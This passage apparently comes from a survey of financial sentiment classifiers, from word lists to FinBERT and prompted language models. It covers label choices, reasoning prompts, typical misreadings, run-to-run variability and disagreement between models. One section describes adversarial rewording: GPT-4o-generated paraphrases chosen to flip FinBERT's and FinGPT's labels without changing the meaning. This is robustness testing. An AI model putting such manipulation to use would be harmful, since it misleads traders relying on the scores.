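A correlation with earnings surprises is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the release itself announces the earnings. A classifier that gives "record quarterly profit" a high score is detecting a surprise that investors learn about at the same moment. Predicting the next surprise is much harder. Liu and colleagues tested this on the transcripts of 2,688 earnings calls. In random pairs of one company that went on to beat its forecast and one that went on to miss it, GPT-6 Luna gave the first a higher score 56.4% of the time and FinBERT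 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The lack of correlation with next-day returns could mean that there is no link, or that the test was too small to find one. With n observations, a correlation has to exceed about 1.96/√(n − 1) to be significant at the usual 5% level. For 221 releases this is

1.96 / √220 ≈ 0.13.

Correlations between news scores and subsequent returns are usually well under 0.1. If the true correlation were 0.05, a sample of 221 releases would have about an 11% chance of detecting it. Bisharat and Hean would have needed about 3,100 releases for an 80% chance. That is 52 years of reports from their 15 companies, or one year of reports from about 800 companies.

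Such a small correlation could still be profitable to trade on. Next-day returns in this sample had a standard deviation of 6.2%, so with a correlation of 0.05, a score one standard deviation higher would go with a return about 0.05 × 6.2% = 0.31% higher. Buying and selling would cost 0.10% at the 5 basis points per trade that Kirtac assumes.

The test's measure of returns also makes a link harder to find. Some of the 15 companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Walmart, usually report before the market opens, so most of the price reaction happens before that day's close and the next-day return leaves it out. The returns also include movements of the whole market, which add noise. The test therefore neither confirms nor rules out a useful link between the tone of earnings releases and returns.

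Liu and colleagues used tweets about shares to predict whether the price would go up or down the next day, in three datasets with 1,231, 2,334 and 2,632 cases. The correlation between predicted and actual direction was between −0.02 and 0.06 for both GPT-6 Luna and Jev. Averaged over all 6,197 cases, it was about 0.00 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.01 for Jev. With that many independent cases, a correlation above 0.025 would have been statistically significant. This is good evidence that a few days of tweets do not help much in predicting the next day's price. It provides little evidence about company announcements, which contain new facts more often than tweets do.

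### Human labels and price labels

The PhraseBank has human labels, which are guesses at a price effect, while Kirtac uses price labels, which record what the price did afterwards.

A human label doesn't show what investors expected, whether the news was new, or how large its effect was. A 1% rise in sales and a doubling of profit are both labelled "positive". A price label reflects expectations and the size of the effect, because both influence how far the price moves, but it also reflects everything else that moved the price. If a company reports a good quarter an hour before a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, the price label for its report may well be negative.

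Price labels also depend on choices that have no single right answer, such as the benchmark. Kirtac compares each share with the market, which removes the effect of market-wide news. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (Aigner, 2026) describes a system from the vendor Tradeflags that instead learns from how S&P 500 futures move around each headline. If the index is rising when a company announces a loss, the system learns to treat such headlines as good news.

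Another choice is how far the price must move to count. Karaoglu and Gowda call a return neutral if it lies within

±0.5 × σ × √W,

where σ is the share's recent daily volatility and W is the number of trading days. For a share with a volatility of 2% and a window of five days, the band is ±2.2%, so a 2% rise is neutral. If they had used 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same rise would be positive. Liu and colleagues instead dropped all moves between −0.5% and +0.55% from their tweet data, which makes the task look cleaner than trading is, because a trader cannot know in advance which days will be quiet.

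Karaoglu and Gowda tested the same five models on both kinds of label. The models are FinBERT, FinGPT (a language model fine-tuned on financial news), two general-purpose models, and a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For the price labels, they used news about 20 US companies, windows of one to 31 days, and start dates between April 2025 and January 2026. They tuned their system on 12 of the companies and tested it on the other eight.

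| Model | Unanimous PhraseBank sentences (%) | All PhraseBank sentences (%) | Price labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | 98.7 | 92.0 | 38.0 |
| FinBERT | 97.2 | 89.0 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1 | 80.4 | 30.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.0 | 80.4 | 35.9 |
| RoBERTa | 67.3 | 61.1 | 37.5 |
| Always "neutral" | 61 | 59 | 48.4 |

On price labels, no model beat a program that always answers "neutral", and RoBERTa, by far the worst on the PhraseBank, came within a point of the best. All the models except RoBERTa found just one of the 38 price falls. RoBERTa found nine, but it was the only model whose decision thresholds Karaoglu and Gowda had tuned for the task. The 192 price cases amount to only about 32 separate situations, because they cover eight companies on four start dates, with six overlapping windows for each.

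Accuracy on the two kinds of label is not on the same scale. If scores and returns follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ, the score gets the direction of the return right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to an accuracy of 51.6%. That would be very poor on human labels, but it may be enough on price labels. If the price typically moves by 5%, as these large companies' shares do after earnings, a trader who pays 0.1% in costs breaks even at 51% accuracy. With moves of 1%, the trader would need 55%. Accuracy on price labels therefore has to be judged against costs and the size of price moves, and accuracy on the PhraseBank is not a substitute for it.

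### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps them with mathematics and logic. Vamvourellis and Mehta, of the asset manager BlackRock, tested whether it also helps with sentiment. They ran three OpenAI models on the whole PhraseBank with four prompts. They told the models to give the label straight away, to reason briefly first, to reason at length first, or to give the label and then explain it.

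GPT-4o without reasoning agreed most closely with the human labels. Reasoning lowered agreement most on the easy sentences. On sentences the annotators labelled unanimously, GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.890 without reasoning, 0.776 with short reasoning and 0.799 with long reasoning. On the most contested sentences, the differences were much smaller (0.552, 0.504 and 0.534). The third model, o3-mini, reasons internally whatever the prompt, and scored 0.797 on the unanimous sentences even when asked for only the label.

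The errors were mainly neutral sentences that the models labelled positive. With GPT-4.1, these rose from 14% to 21% of all sentences when it used short reasoning. o3-mini treated a company's presence in a few US towns as evidence that its business was growing. In other cases, the model's reasoning was arguably better than the annotators' label. Annotators usually labelled a 1% rise in sales positive, while models that used long reasoning sometimes labelled it neutral because so small a rise might mean little. Vamvourellis and Mehta point out that only financial outcomes could show which label was right.

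They also found that models' longer answers matched the label less often. This does not prove that long reasoning causes errors, since models may write more about sentences that are hard to classify.

Tests of newer models do not clearly show whether reasoning improves accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5, which reasons before answering by default, was less accurate than the older and smaller GPT-4o mini at every level of annotator agreement (93.5% against 95.2% on sentences where annotators were unanimous). GPT-6 Luna scored 96% answering directly, without written reasoning. But neither test compared one model with and without reasoning, so the differences may have other causes.

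Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, measured the effect of reasoning in newer open models, though on film reviews, product reviews and social-media comments instead of financial text. Averaged over all their tests, reasoning lowered F1 by 4.8 points with two classes and by 3.6 points with five, and raised it by 2.0 points with 27 classes of emotion. The large losses came mostly from models trained to reason all the time. In models that let users turn reasoning on or off, such as Qwen3, turning it on improved the two-class results in 9 of 14 comparisons and the five-class results in 6 of 14, usually by little, and answers typically took several times as long. On a three-class task like the PhraseBank, reasoning in such models would probably have a small effect in either direction.

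The result may be different when models are judged by how well a portfolio based on their answers performs. *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) compares Qwen3 with reasoning on and off at identifying the causes of sudden market-wide jumps from news. A portfolio that used the answers to manage jump risk had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 with reasoning and 0.39 without. Finding the cause of a jump is harder than labelling a sentence, and this is one portfolio on past data. Still, a firm that chose its settings by PhraseBank accuracy alone would probably have switched reasoning off.

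## Which texts do they misread, and why?

Financial sentiment classifiers make many of their mistakes on a few kinds of text, such as reports of shrinking losses, figures without a word like "rose", mixed news, and stories about several companies. Some of these mistakes come from wording that a person would read correctly. Others happen because the text leaves out information the classifier needs. For example, the effect of a profit report depends on what analysts had forecast, and a classifier that receives only the report cannot take that into account.

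### The same news in different words

Some classifiers misread a sentence when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't. In *Sentiment Spin* (2023), Leippold, of the University of Zurich, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to reword negative sentences from the Financial PhraseBank. Word lists failed on nearly 99% of them, because a sentence can report bad news without using any listed word. Classifiers based on BERT were robust to the rewording.

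They did much worse in a later test. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, had the stronger GPT-4o reword sentences from the PhraseBank, a set of tweets about financial news (TFNS) and a set of news headlines (SEntFiN). They then ran FinBERT and FinGPT on the new versions. The *Journal of Banking and Finance* published the paper in 2026, and Johnsen (2026), in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, which discusses the published version, reports these results:

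| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the PhraseBank, original wording | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on the PhraseBank, reworded | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Labels that changed, PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Labels that changed, tweets | 54% | low 40s |
| Labels that changed, headlines | 50% | low 40s |

Memorisation of the original wording is not the main cause of the label changes. Both classifiers had trained on PhraseBank sentences, but FinBERT's labels changed even more often on the tweets and headlines, which it had not seen in training.

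These figures are worst cases because Leippold and Turetken selected rewordings likely to mislead the classifier. They also relied on GPT-4o to confirm that the sentiment had stayed the same, so a few of the changed labels may be correct. Klement, in *Tripping up sentiment indicators*, an investment commentary, argues that the results matter even if nobody manipulates the news, because reporters at different agencies word the same event differently. That is plausible, but ordinary differences in wording will change far fewer labels than 30% to 54%, and Leippold and Turetken did not measure how many.

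The selection probably also explains why BERT-type classifiers did well in 2023 and badly in 2024. The earlier rewordings targeted word lists, while the later ones targeted these classifiers.

### Falling losses and other double negatives

*Example: "Norvale's net loss fell to 3 million from 8 million."*

A falling loss is good news, even though "loss" and "fell" both usually appear in bad news. According to Johnsen, FinBERT can label a sentence positive when it says a company's net loss "narrowed", but negative when it says the loss "fell" or "dropped". The same happens with shrinking deficits.

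The likely cause is shortcut learning, in which a network picks up a pattern that works on most of its training examples but is not the real rule. In financial news, "fell" usually describes sales, profit or a share price, so a classifier can get most of its training sentences right by linking the word with the negative label. Training then does little to teach it that the label depends on what fell.

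Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the key financial term with its opposite in 317 sentences that named a company and gave a figure, so that "profit" became "loss" and "revenue" became "cost". This reversed the news, but FinBERT gave the same label as before in 288 cases (90.9%). It labelled a 16% drop in the Austrian postal company's "earnings" negative, and did the same when "earnings" was changed to "losses". It labelled a rise in Neste Oil's operating profit positive, and also the same rise in its operating cost.

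FinBERT did get some reversals right. It gave a positive label to a sentence saying that the Finnish clothing company Marimekko's operating profit grew to 8.2 million euros, and a negative label when "profit" was replaced with "loss". A growing loss is easier to classify than a falling one because the word "loss" points to the correct label.

Cioboata and Bildea also checked whether the swap had changed how FinBERT splits text into tokens. The number of tokens stayed the same in 96% of the pairs, and the failure rate was about 91% whether or not the number changed. The problem therefore seems to lie in what FinBERT learned about the words. By the paper's counts, FinBERT failed more often on negative sentences, keeping the same label in 94 of 100, than on positive ones, where it did so in 191 of 213. The paper's text, however, describes positive sentences as more vulnerable.

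The 90.9% figure needs some caution, because a language model did the swapping and some of the new sentences may not be exact opposites. A rise in operating costs, for example, may accompany a rise in sales. On the other hand, the study counts any change of label as a success for FinBERT, including a change from positive to neutral, so FinBERT may have labelled fewer than 29 of the reversed sentences correctly.

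Word lists count "loss" as negative whatever the context, so they also misread a company's denial of bad news. In "Norvale expects no further losses from the litigation", the Loughran-McDonald method would ignore the "no" and count both "losses" and "litigation" as negative.

### Numbers without a direction word

*Example: "Norvale's operating profit was 5.6 million, compared with 5.1 million a year earlier."*

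When a sentence gives two profit figures, a person can compare them and see that profit went up. FinBERT and FinGPT rely on words like "rose" and "down", and without one they often miss the change, especially if the earlier figure comes first. Araci noticed this weakness in FinBERT in 2019, and Leippold and Turetken found it in FinGPT.

BERT-type models treat a number as one or more tokens, like any other text. When a sentence shows a change only by giving figures for two years, a classifier has to match each figure to its year and work out which is larger. Training on a few thousand labelled sentences does little to teach this, because most news sentences also state the direction in words, which the classifier can use instead.

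Classifiers can mislabel a sentence even when it contains direction words. In Johnsen's example, a classifier can label "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" positive, then label the sentence neutral when it is reworded to leave out the percentage and use "increased" and "up" for the same two figures. The example shows how hard it can be to predict which wordings will fail.

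### Trigger words

*Example: "Norvale expects sales to fall between 950 million and 1 billion euros."*

A single word strongly linked to one label can outweigh the rest of the sentence. When a company expects sales to "fall between" two figures, the phrase only gives a range, and without last year's sales for comparison the sentence is neutral. FinBERT labels a similar sentence negative because of "fall", but labels the same forecast neutral when the company expects sales "to be" in that range.

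The Harvard dictionary made a similar mistake with "mine". Unlike a dictionary, FinBERT takes the surrounding words into account, so it could in principle separate the two meanings of "fall". Its training data presumably contained too few sentences with the harmless meaning for it to learn the difference.

### Contrast

*Example: "Norvale beat revenue forecasts but cut its guidance for the year."*

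Guidance is a company's own forecast of its results. When a sentence reports good past results but weak guidance, a classifier with three labels has to choose one. A word list counts words from both halves, so its score depends on which half has more listed words. Investors often care more about the guidance, because a share's price depends on future profits.

Kirtac looked at cases like this in which LLaMA-3 was right and FinBERT or the word list was wrong, and found that LLaMA-3 gave more weight to the part about the future. Deleting words partly confirmed this. Removing a contrasting clause, a negation or a verb of guidance changed the larger models' probabilities more than removing other words did.

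A mixed sentence may have no single correct label. In *Target-aware Financial Sentiment*, Shasharina and Johnsen invented the headline "Nvidia shares rise, but investors worry about valuations" and labelled it negative for Nvidia, because a cautious investor would focus on the risk. A trader who follows price trends could reasonably call it positive. A firm has to decide which label it wants before it can count errors on such texts.

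### Hedged wording

*Example: "Norvale reported strong revenues despite market conditions."*

Words like "despite", "may" and "could" soften a statement, and sometimes the classifier should soften its score too. News that a company "could" return to profit is weaker than news that it has. But in the example, the hedge arguably makes the result more impressive, since Norvale did well in a difficult market.

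Kabalisa (2026), in *SenseAI*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two related models called strongly positive news "slightly bullish" rather than "bullish". They labelled 61.3% of 1,439 news items on 40 US companies "slightly bullish" and only 2.2% "bullish". A reviewer with finance training changed about half of all the labels by one small step and never changed one from bullish to bearish or the reverse. A fund that sized its positions by the strength of the score would buy too little of the shares with the best news.

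The evidence for this softening is weak. There was only one reviewer, and Kabalisa is offering the dataset for sale. Much company news really is mildly positive, so the 61.3% alone does not prove softening. The corrections are counted by size but not by direction. The softening did not appear in bad news, where the models chose "bearish" (4.8%) more often than "slightly bearish" (2.2%).

### How often each kind of text goes wrong

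Examples of errors don't show how common those errors are. Kirtac had two people sort 1,200 news articles into six types and measured three classifiers' accuracy on each type. An answer counted as correct if it matched Kirtac's three-day price label, not a human label.

| Type of text | Share of articles | Word list | FinBERT | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple good or bad news | 22% | 64.1% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
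| Negation | 13% | 46.2% | 68.1% | 78.1% |
| Contrast | 18% | 43.8% | 69.4% | 80.3% |
| Guidance about the future | 17% | 49.1% | 71.2% | 82.6% |
| Figures that need context | 16% | 51.9% | 70.1% | 77.4% |
| Ambiguous events | 14% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 75.9% |

The word list did worst on contrast and negation, where it was right less than half the time. FinBERT did somewhat better on simple news than on everything else. LLaMA-3's performance varied least between types of text, and its lead over the word list was about twice as large on contrast as on simple news.

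The smaller gaps may be due to chance. The negation group has about 156 articles, which gives a margin of error of

±1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 156) ≈ ±7 percentage points

for FinBERT. The data therefore cannot show whether FinBERT finds negation harder than contrast. The gap of 20 points between the word list's results on simple news and on contrast is too large to be chance.

The figures themselves are also open to doubt. In another table, Kirtac gives the word list an accuracy of 50.3% on the full test data. It was right on 51.1% of the shares that beat the market and 52.4% of those that did not. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of those two numbers, so it cannot be lower than both. A third table gives the word-list portfolio an average gain of 0.08% a day but a total loss of 9%. Over some 400 trading days, that average would normally compound to a gain of more than 25%.

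LLaMA-3's accuracy on the full test data, 78.7%, is also surprisingly high. If scores and returns follow a normal distribution, accuracy that high would mean a correlation of about 0.78 between them, many times the usual figure for news scores. The table is therefore a better guide to which texts are hard for a word list than to how often any of the classifiers is right.

Bisharat and Hean compared error rates on PhraseBank sentences that contain negation, words of uncertainty or financial jargon. Word lists made the most errors in every group and fine-tuned classifiers the fewest, with prompted models generally in between. The comparison favours the fine-tuned classifiers because several of them had trained on these sentences. Sorting by keywords also misses some of the hardest cases, such as "net loss fell", where "fell" reverses the sentiment of "loss" without a word like "not" or "never".

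### Several companies in one story

*Example: "AMD warned of slowing demand, while Nvidia said its orders were still strong."*

A text can be bad news for the chipmaker AMD and good news for its rival Nvidia. FinBERT outputs one set of probabilities for the whole text, and nothing in its input identifies the company the user cares about. It therefore gives both companies the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

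News about the market can cause the same problem. Shasharina and Johnsen ran FinBERT on the headline "Tech stocks flat, investors cautious, Nvidia shares rally" and got a negative label, although Nvidia's shares were rising. FinBERT also gave a strongly negative label to a headline about investors at an Nvidia conference who worried about inflation, even though their worry had nothing to do with Nvidia. The researchers wrote these headlines to provoke errors and do not report how often they occur in real news.

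Shasharina and Johnsen explain why scoring only the sentences that name the company does not solve the problem. If one sentence reports that Nvidia has published its results and the next says that "the guidance" was weak, the filter removes the second sentence, which contains the news. Writers also replace a name with "it" or "the chipmaker", and a comparison loses its meaning without the other company.

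Prompted models can do better because the prompt can name the company, but they too sometimes apply sentiment about one company to another. *SILC-EFSA* (2024) describes a text that reported a rise in Twitter's share price and also mentioned Tesla. A fine-tuned language model labelled both companies positive, though only the Twitter label was right. The error disappeared when the model checked its answer against three examples of corrected mistakes. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026) cites research in which models trained on labels for each company outperformed models that were only prompted.

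Trading strategies can avoid the problem by dropping any story that covers more than one company. Kirtac's strategy does this, but the filter removed more than a third of the news.

### Good news that falls short of expectations

*Example: "Norvale's earnings per share rose to $2.00 from $1.70."*

A classifier may correctly label a sentence about a company's earnings as positive, but the shares will probably fall if analysts had forecast higher earnings. The sentence doesn't include the forecast, so the label is a poor guide to the price. A firm can solve this by adding the forecast to the text, provided that the classifier uses it.

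Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, tested whether six small language models do. She wrote artificial earnings announcements and asked each model whether the share's next-day return, adjusted for the market, would be positive or negative. The announcements varied in three ways:

- The share price had recently gone up or down.
- The accompanying commentary was upbeat or gloomy, and the announcement described it as opinion without new facts.
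- The company's earnings stayed the same, but the analysts' forecast was either lower or higher, so that the company beat it or missed it.

The table shows how many percentage points the model's probability of a positive return changed when each input switched from bad to good. The last column shows the share of cases in which the model, when asked directly, correctly identified whether the company had beaten the forecast.

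| Model (billions of parameters) | Price trend | Tone of commentary | Beat instead of miss | Recognised beat or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 55.2% |
| TinyLlama (1.1) | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 16.6 | 30.4 | −0.2 | 63.5% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7) | 6.3 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 51.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8) | 20.8 | 45.0 | 6.6 | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7.6) | 10.7 | 9.8 | 86.8 | 95.8% |

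In five of the six models, tone mattered more than whether the company had beaten its forecast, though neither had much effect in TinyLlama. On the direct question, the four smallest models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they probably could not compare the two figures reliably. Phi-3.5-mini usually could, but its prediction still depended far more on the commentary than on that comparison.

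The largest model relied mainly on the forecast, and today's leading models, which are much larger, would probably do the same. But a firm that scores a million articles a day has good reason to use small models. The announcements were artificial and the six models differ in more than size, so firms would have to run a similar test on their own model.

### The same news at a different time

*Example: "US employers added more jobs than forecast last month."*

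The effect on shares depends on the outlook for interest rates, as in the jobs report that Zhang and Zhang describe. The sentence includes the forecast but not the state of the economy. The right answer also depends on the asset. Signs of a strong economy often lower bond prices by making higher interest rates more likely, so a classifier trained on news about shares may give a bond trader the wrong direction.

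Zhang and Zhang's other example is Cathie Wood, the founder of the ARK Innovation fund. Before 2022, news of her trades tended to coincide with gains in the shares of fast-growing companies. In 2022 and 2023 the link was weaker or even negative. They offer this as an illustration, not a measured result.

When annotators label a sentence without any context, they choose one typical interpretation, and a classifier trained on their labels repeats it whatever the economy is doing. A classifier trained on price labels instead learns how prices reacted in its training years. If interest rates were low in those years, it may learn that strong employment is good for shares and keep predicting this after the relationship has reversed. A firm can detect this form of drift only by continuing to check the scores after the classifier is in use.

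### Tweets and languages other than English

Tweets seem to be harder to classify than news sentences. In Leippold and Turetken's tests, rewording changed 54% of FinBERT's labels on tweets, compared with 30% on the PhraseBank. But FinBERT had been trained on PhraseBank sentences, and it did nearly as badly on headlines, so unfamiliar text may explain much of the difference. The tweets are also about financial news and are probably closer to headlines than to jokes on a traders' forum, so the result is weak evidence of how classifiers handle irony, slang or emoji. Zhang and Zhang point out that few studies compare the quality of different sources, and they suspect that posts on specialist investment sites are more useful than general social media.

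There is much less evidence on languages other than English. The PhraseBank, Kirtac's news and the tweets and headlines in the rewording tests are all in English. *SILC-EFSA* also tested Chinese texts and found that language models made serious errors on them too, which it attributes to the Chinese models' lack of financial training. In both languages, its correction step often failed to fix mistakes about where a company's name begins and ends. However, Bisharat and Hean cite a study by Jang and Wu (2026) in which language models could analyse the sentiment of non-English management reports.

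A bank that monitors borrowers in several countries can't assume that a classifier's accuracy in English will hold in other languages. It also can't translate a word list and expect the same results, because the ordinary words that have a special financial meaning, like "liability", differ from one language to another.

### Why a reversed label costs more than a neutral one

Classifiers mostly confuse neutral texts with positive or negative ones, as in the tests by Vamvourellis and Mehta. Even weak classifiers rarely confuse positive with negative. The classifier in *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) agreed with the correct labels only a little more often than chance, but it confused bullish with bearish texts in just 99 cases, or 3.7% of the total. One reason is that most of the texts were neutral, so there were fewer bullish and bearish texts to confuse.

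Reversed labels cost a trader more than wrongly neutral ones. If a reversed label leads a fund to short $600,000 of Norvale shares before a 1% rise, the fund loses $6,000 instead of gaining $6,000. With a neutral label, it doesn't trade and only misses the gain, so the error costs half as much.

For many positive stories of this kind, the average gain per story before trading costs is

G × (1 − a − 2b),

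where G is the gain from a correct label, a is the share of stories that the classifier labels neutral and b is the share it labels negative. Consider two classifiers that each get 40% of the stories wrong. If one labels 35% neutral and 5% negative, the fund earns 55% of G, or $3,300 a story. If the other labels 20% neutral and 20% negative, it earns 40% of G, or $2,400. These shares are invented, but the two classifiers in the rewording tests differed in a similar way.

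When rewording changed a FinGPT label, the change was usually from positive to neutral. Rewording turned 35% of FinGPT's positive labels neutral on the tweets and 36% on the headlines, but it turned fewer than 11% negative on any of the three datasets. FinBERT reversed more labels, with over 20% of its positive labels turning negative on the PhraseBank. Johnsen suggests that FinGPT's broader training makes it fall back on neutral when familiar words are missing, while FinBERT reacts strongly to whichever words remain. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

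Johnsen concludes that the gap between the two models is larger for traders than the share of changed labels suggests. This is true for a fund that buys on good news and shorts on bad news. But for a bank monitoring its borrowers, a neutral label on bad news can be the worse mistake, because nobody may read the story.

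## Does the same text always get the same score, and does stated confidence reveal errors?

A word list gives a text the same score every time because it only counts words. A fine-tuned classifier such as FinBERT does too, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, because its parameters stay fixed after training. Their scores change only if someone edits the word list or retrains or replaces the classifier. A prompted language model's score can also change between two runs of the same prompt, or when a user rewords the prompt.

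### Running the same prompt twice

A prompted model selects each token from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token in proportion to its probability. If it has to answer "positive" or "negative" and gives "positive" a probability of p, two runs will disagree with probability

2 × p × (1 − p).

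If a classifier chooses between two labels and gives a text one of them with probability p on each independent run, two runs give different labels 2% of the time when p is 0.99 and 48% of the time when p is 0.6. The labels that change between runs are therefore mostly those of borderline texts.

The same prompt can produce different outputs even at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Servers process many requests together, which can change how they round numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and every later token depends on that choice. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models on financial tasks, such as answering questions from documents, and ran each prompt 16 times. At a temperature of 0, two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were perfectly consistent. Llama 3.3 70B was 75%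 consistent on the document questions, and GPT-OSS-120B was only 12.5% consistent over all tasks. One-word sentiment labels would probably be more stable, since a long answer has more places where runs can diverge.

Some models don't offer the setting at all. GPT-5-mini, for example, does not allow a custom temperature, according to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026).

Average scores can hide changes in individual answers, because the average stays the same if as many answers turn wrong as turn right. In *QuantEval* (2026), three commercial models answered finance questions three times each at a temperature of 0.7, and their average scores varied by less than one percentage point. Individual answers may still have changed more than that, which matters to a trader who holds positions in individual shares.

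*An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) recommends, among other remedies, running the prompt several times and taking the majority answer. This works well for fairly clear texts. If a single run has a 90% chance of returning "positive", the majority of five runs is "positive" 99% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority is "positive" only 68% of the time, and the firm has paid for five runs. If the model's usual answer is wrong, voting also makes the error more consistent.

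### Changing the prompt or the model version

Changing the prompt seems to affect labels more than rerunning the same prompt does. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) compared the two for three older models, and agreement fell more when the prompt changed. In Vamvourellis and Mehta's more recent PhraseBank tests, asking GPT-4.1 to reason briefly first added so many neutral-to-positive errors that it must have changed the label of at least 7 sentences in 100.

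There is less evidence on new versions of a model. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) used OpenAI's and Google's September 2026 models to rescore 250 earnings calls that they had scored with the companies' earlier models. The rank correlation between the two companies' sentiment scores was 0.91 with the old models and 0.92 with the new ones. This suggests that sentiment scores hold up fairly well after an upgrade, but it compares OpenAI with Google, and a firm that upgrades needs to know how closely the new model's scores match the old one's.

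Providers also retire old model versions, after which nobody can reproduce their scores. A firm that may have to explain a past trade therefore needs to store the score, the prompt and the exact version name at the time of the trade.

### Different models, same text

The 250 calls were part of a larger test. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven low-cost models, each from a different company, score managers' answers to analysts in 1,946 earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024. All the models received the same prompt and ran at a temperature of 0. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.85 for sentiment, the highest of the 13 measures tested, and 0.52 across all 13.

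They also split the variation in sentiment scores into three parts. Differences between calls, on which the models agreed, made up 74%. Another 10% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 16% came from models reacting differently to particular calls. The 10% doesn't affect a strategy that ranks shares using a single model, because a constant shift leaves the order unchanged. It does affect a rule with a fixed cut-off, such as "sell if the score is below −0.2", when a firm changes models.

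Averaging several models makes the ranking more reliable. With k models, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 is

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.16/k).

Reliability is 0.82 for one model, 0.90 for two and 0.97 for all seven, so adding the second model raises it more than adding the other five. Here, reliability means only that another set of models would rank the calls similarly.

The models' scores matched those from the Loughran-McDonald word list much less closely, with a correlation of only 0.29 between the list's scores and the seven-model average. A firm that replaces its word list with a language model is therefore changing what it measures, and its old trading rules may not work with the new scores.

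Models can also apply different definitions to the same passage. In a Best Buy call in November 2024, managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 because of the tariffs, while Qwen's model mentioned the tariffs and gave it 0. More precise instructions don't always help. When Boustanifar and Mansouri asked the models to count specific terms, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words, the average correlation was only 0.23. Some models reported a tenth of the true word count, and one reported more than twice the true count. Ordinary code is safer for such arithmetic.

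### Disagreement about news headlines

In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) studied headlines, which contain much less information than a call. They collected 133,867 headlines about 3,895 US stocks from January 2023 to December 2024 and sent them to models from OpenAI, Microsoft (whose service runs OpenAI's models), Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. They asked the models how each headline could affect the share price over the next day, week and month. For each period, the model had to answer GOOD, BAD or UNKNOWN, give a score from 0 to 100 and add a short explanation. The temperature was again 0.

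One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and moving to a licensing partnership. Over a one-day horizon, four models, including Microsoft's, rated the news GOOD, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it BAD. Microsoft's and OpenAI's services disagreed even though both are built on OpenAI's models. Over a one-month horizon, OpenAI's and Google's ratings were GOOD, and Mistral's was BAD, though its one-day rating was GOOD.

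The table shows how much the models disagreed across all headlines. The last column gives an example of how six labels could split on a headline at the 75th percentile of disagreement. The models disagreed at least this much on about a quarter of headlines.

| Period | Average standard deviation of the six scores | Example of a split at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 8.4 | 3 GOOD, 3 UNKNOWN |
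| Next week | 14.6 | 3 GOOD, 1 UNKNOWN, 2 BAD |
| Next month | 8.3 | 4 GOOD, 2 UNKNOWN |

Changing the time period in the question affected the score at least as much as changing the model. The average score was about 65 when the question was about the next day and about 47 when it was about the next week.

Cheng and colleagues argue that these differences reflect how each model reasons and are not random. They found that two models named more similar causes in their explanations when their labels matched than when their labels differed. This is weak evidence, because the prompt put the explanation after the label. A model that has already written BAD will tend to give a reason for BAD, even if the label was nearly random.

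When the disagreement was one standard deviation higher, the share's return was 0.12% lower over the second to fifth trading days after the news, and 0.33% lower over the second to twentieth. There was no significant relationship with the first day's return. The estimates also imply that trading volume was about 4.6% higher the next day. The usual explanation for the lower returns, from Miller (1977), is that optimists can buy the share but many pessimists can't easily sell it short, so disagreement pushes the price too high and it later falls.

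The models' disagreement may simply reflect ambiguous headlines, which would probably divide human readers too. To test whether investors' use of chatbots plays a part, Cheng and colleagues looked at news released during ChatGPT outages, which stop investors asking ChatGPT about a headline but don't make it less ambiguous. During outages, the relationship between disagreement and the following week's return was 67% weaker.

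Boustanifar and Mansouri, however, found that disagreement among their models about earnings calls did not predict trading volume, price swings or disagreement among analysts. Both results can be right. Cheng and colleagues found the strongest effects on returns in smaller companies, which the S&P 500 leaves out, and they measured disagreement about sentiment alone. Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged disagreement over all 13 measures and studied about 1,900 calls. For large companies, though, there is so far little reason to treat disagreement among models as a trading signal.

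### Internal and declared confidence

A firm that can't check every score would like to know which ones to trust. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, compared the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns to its possible answers with the confidence it declares as a number. They asked it to answer A if a news story was good for the share price and B if it was bad. They define inner confidence as

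C = |p − 1/2|,

where p is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. It ranges from 0, when the two answers are equally likely, to 0.5.

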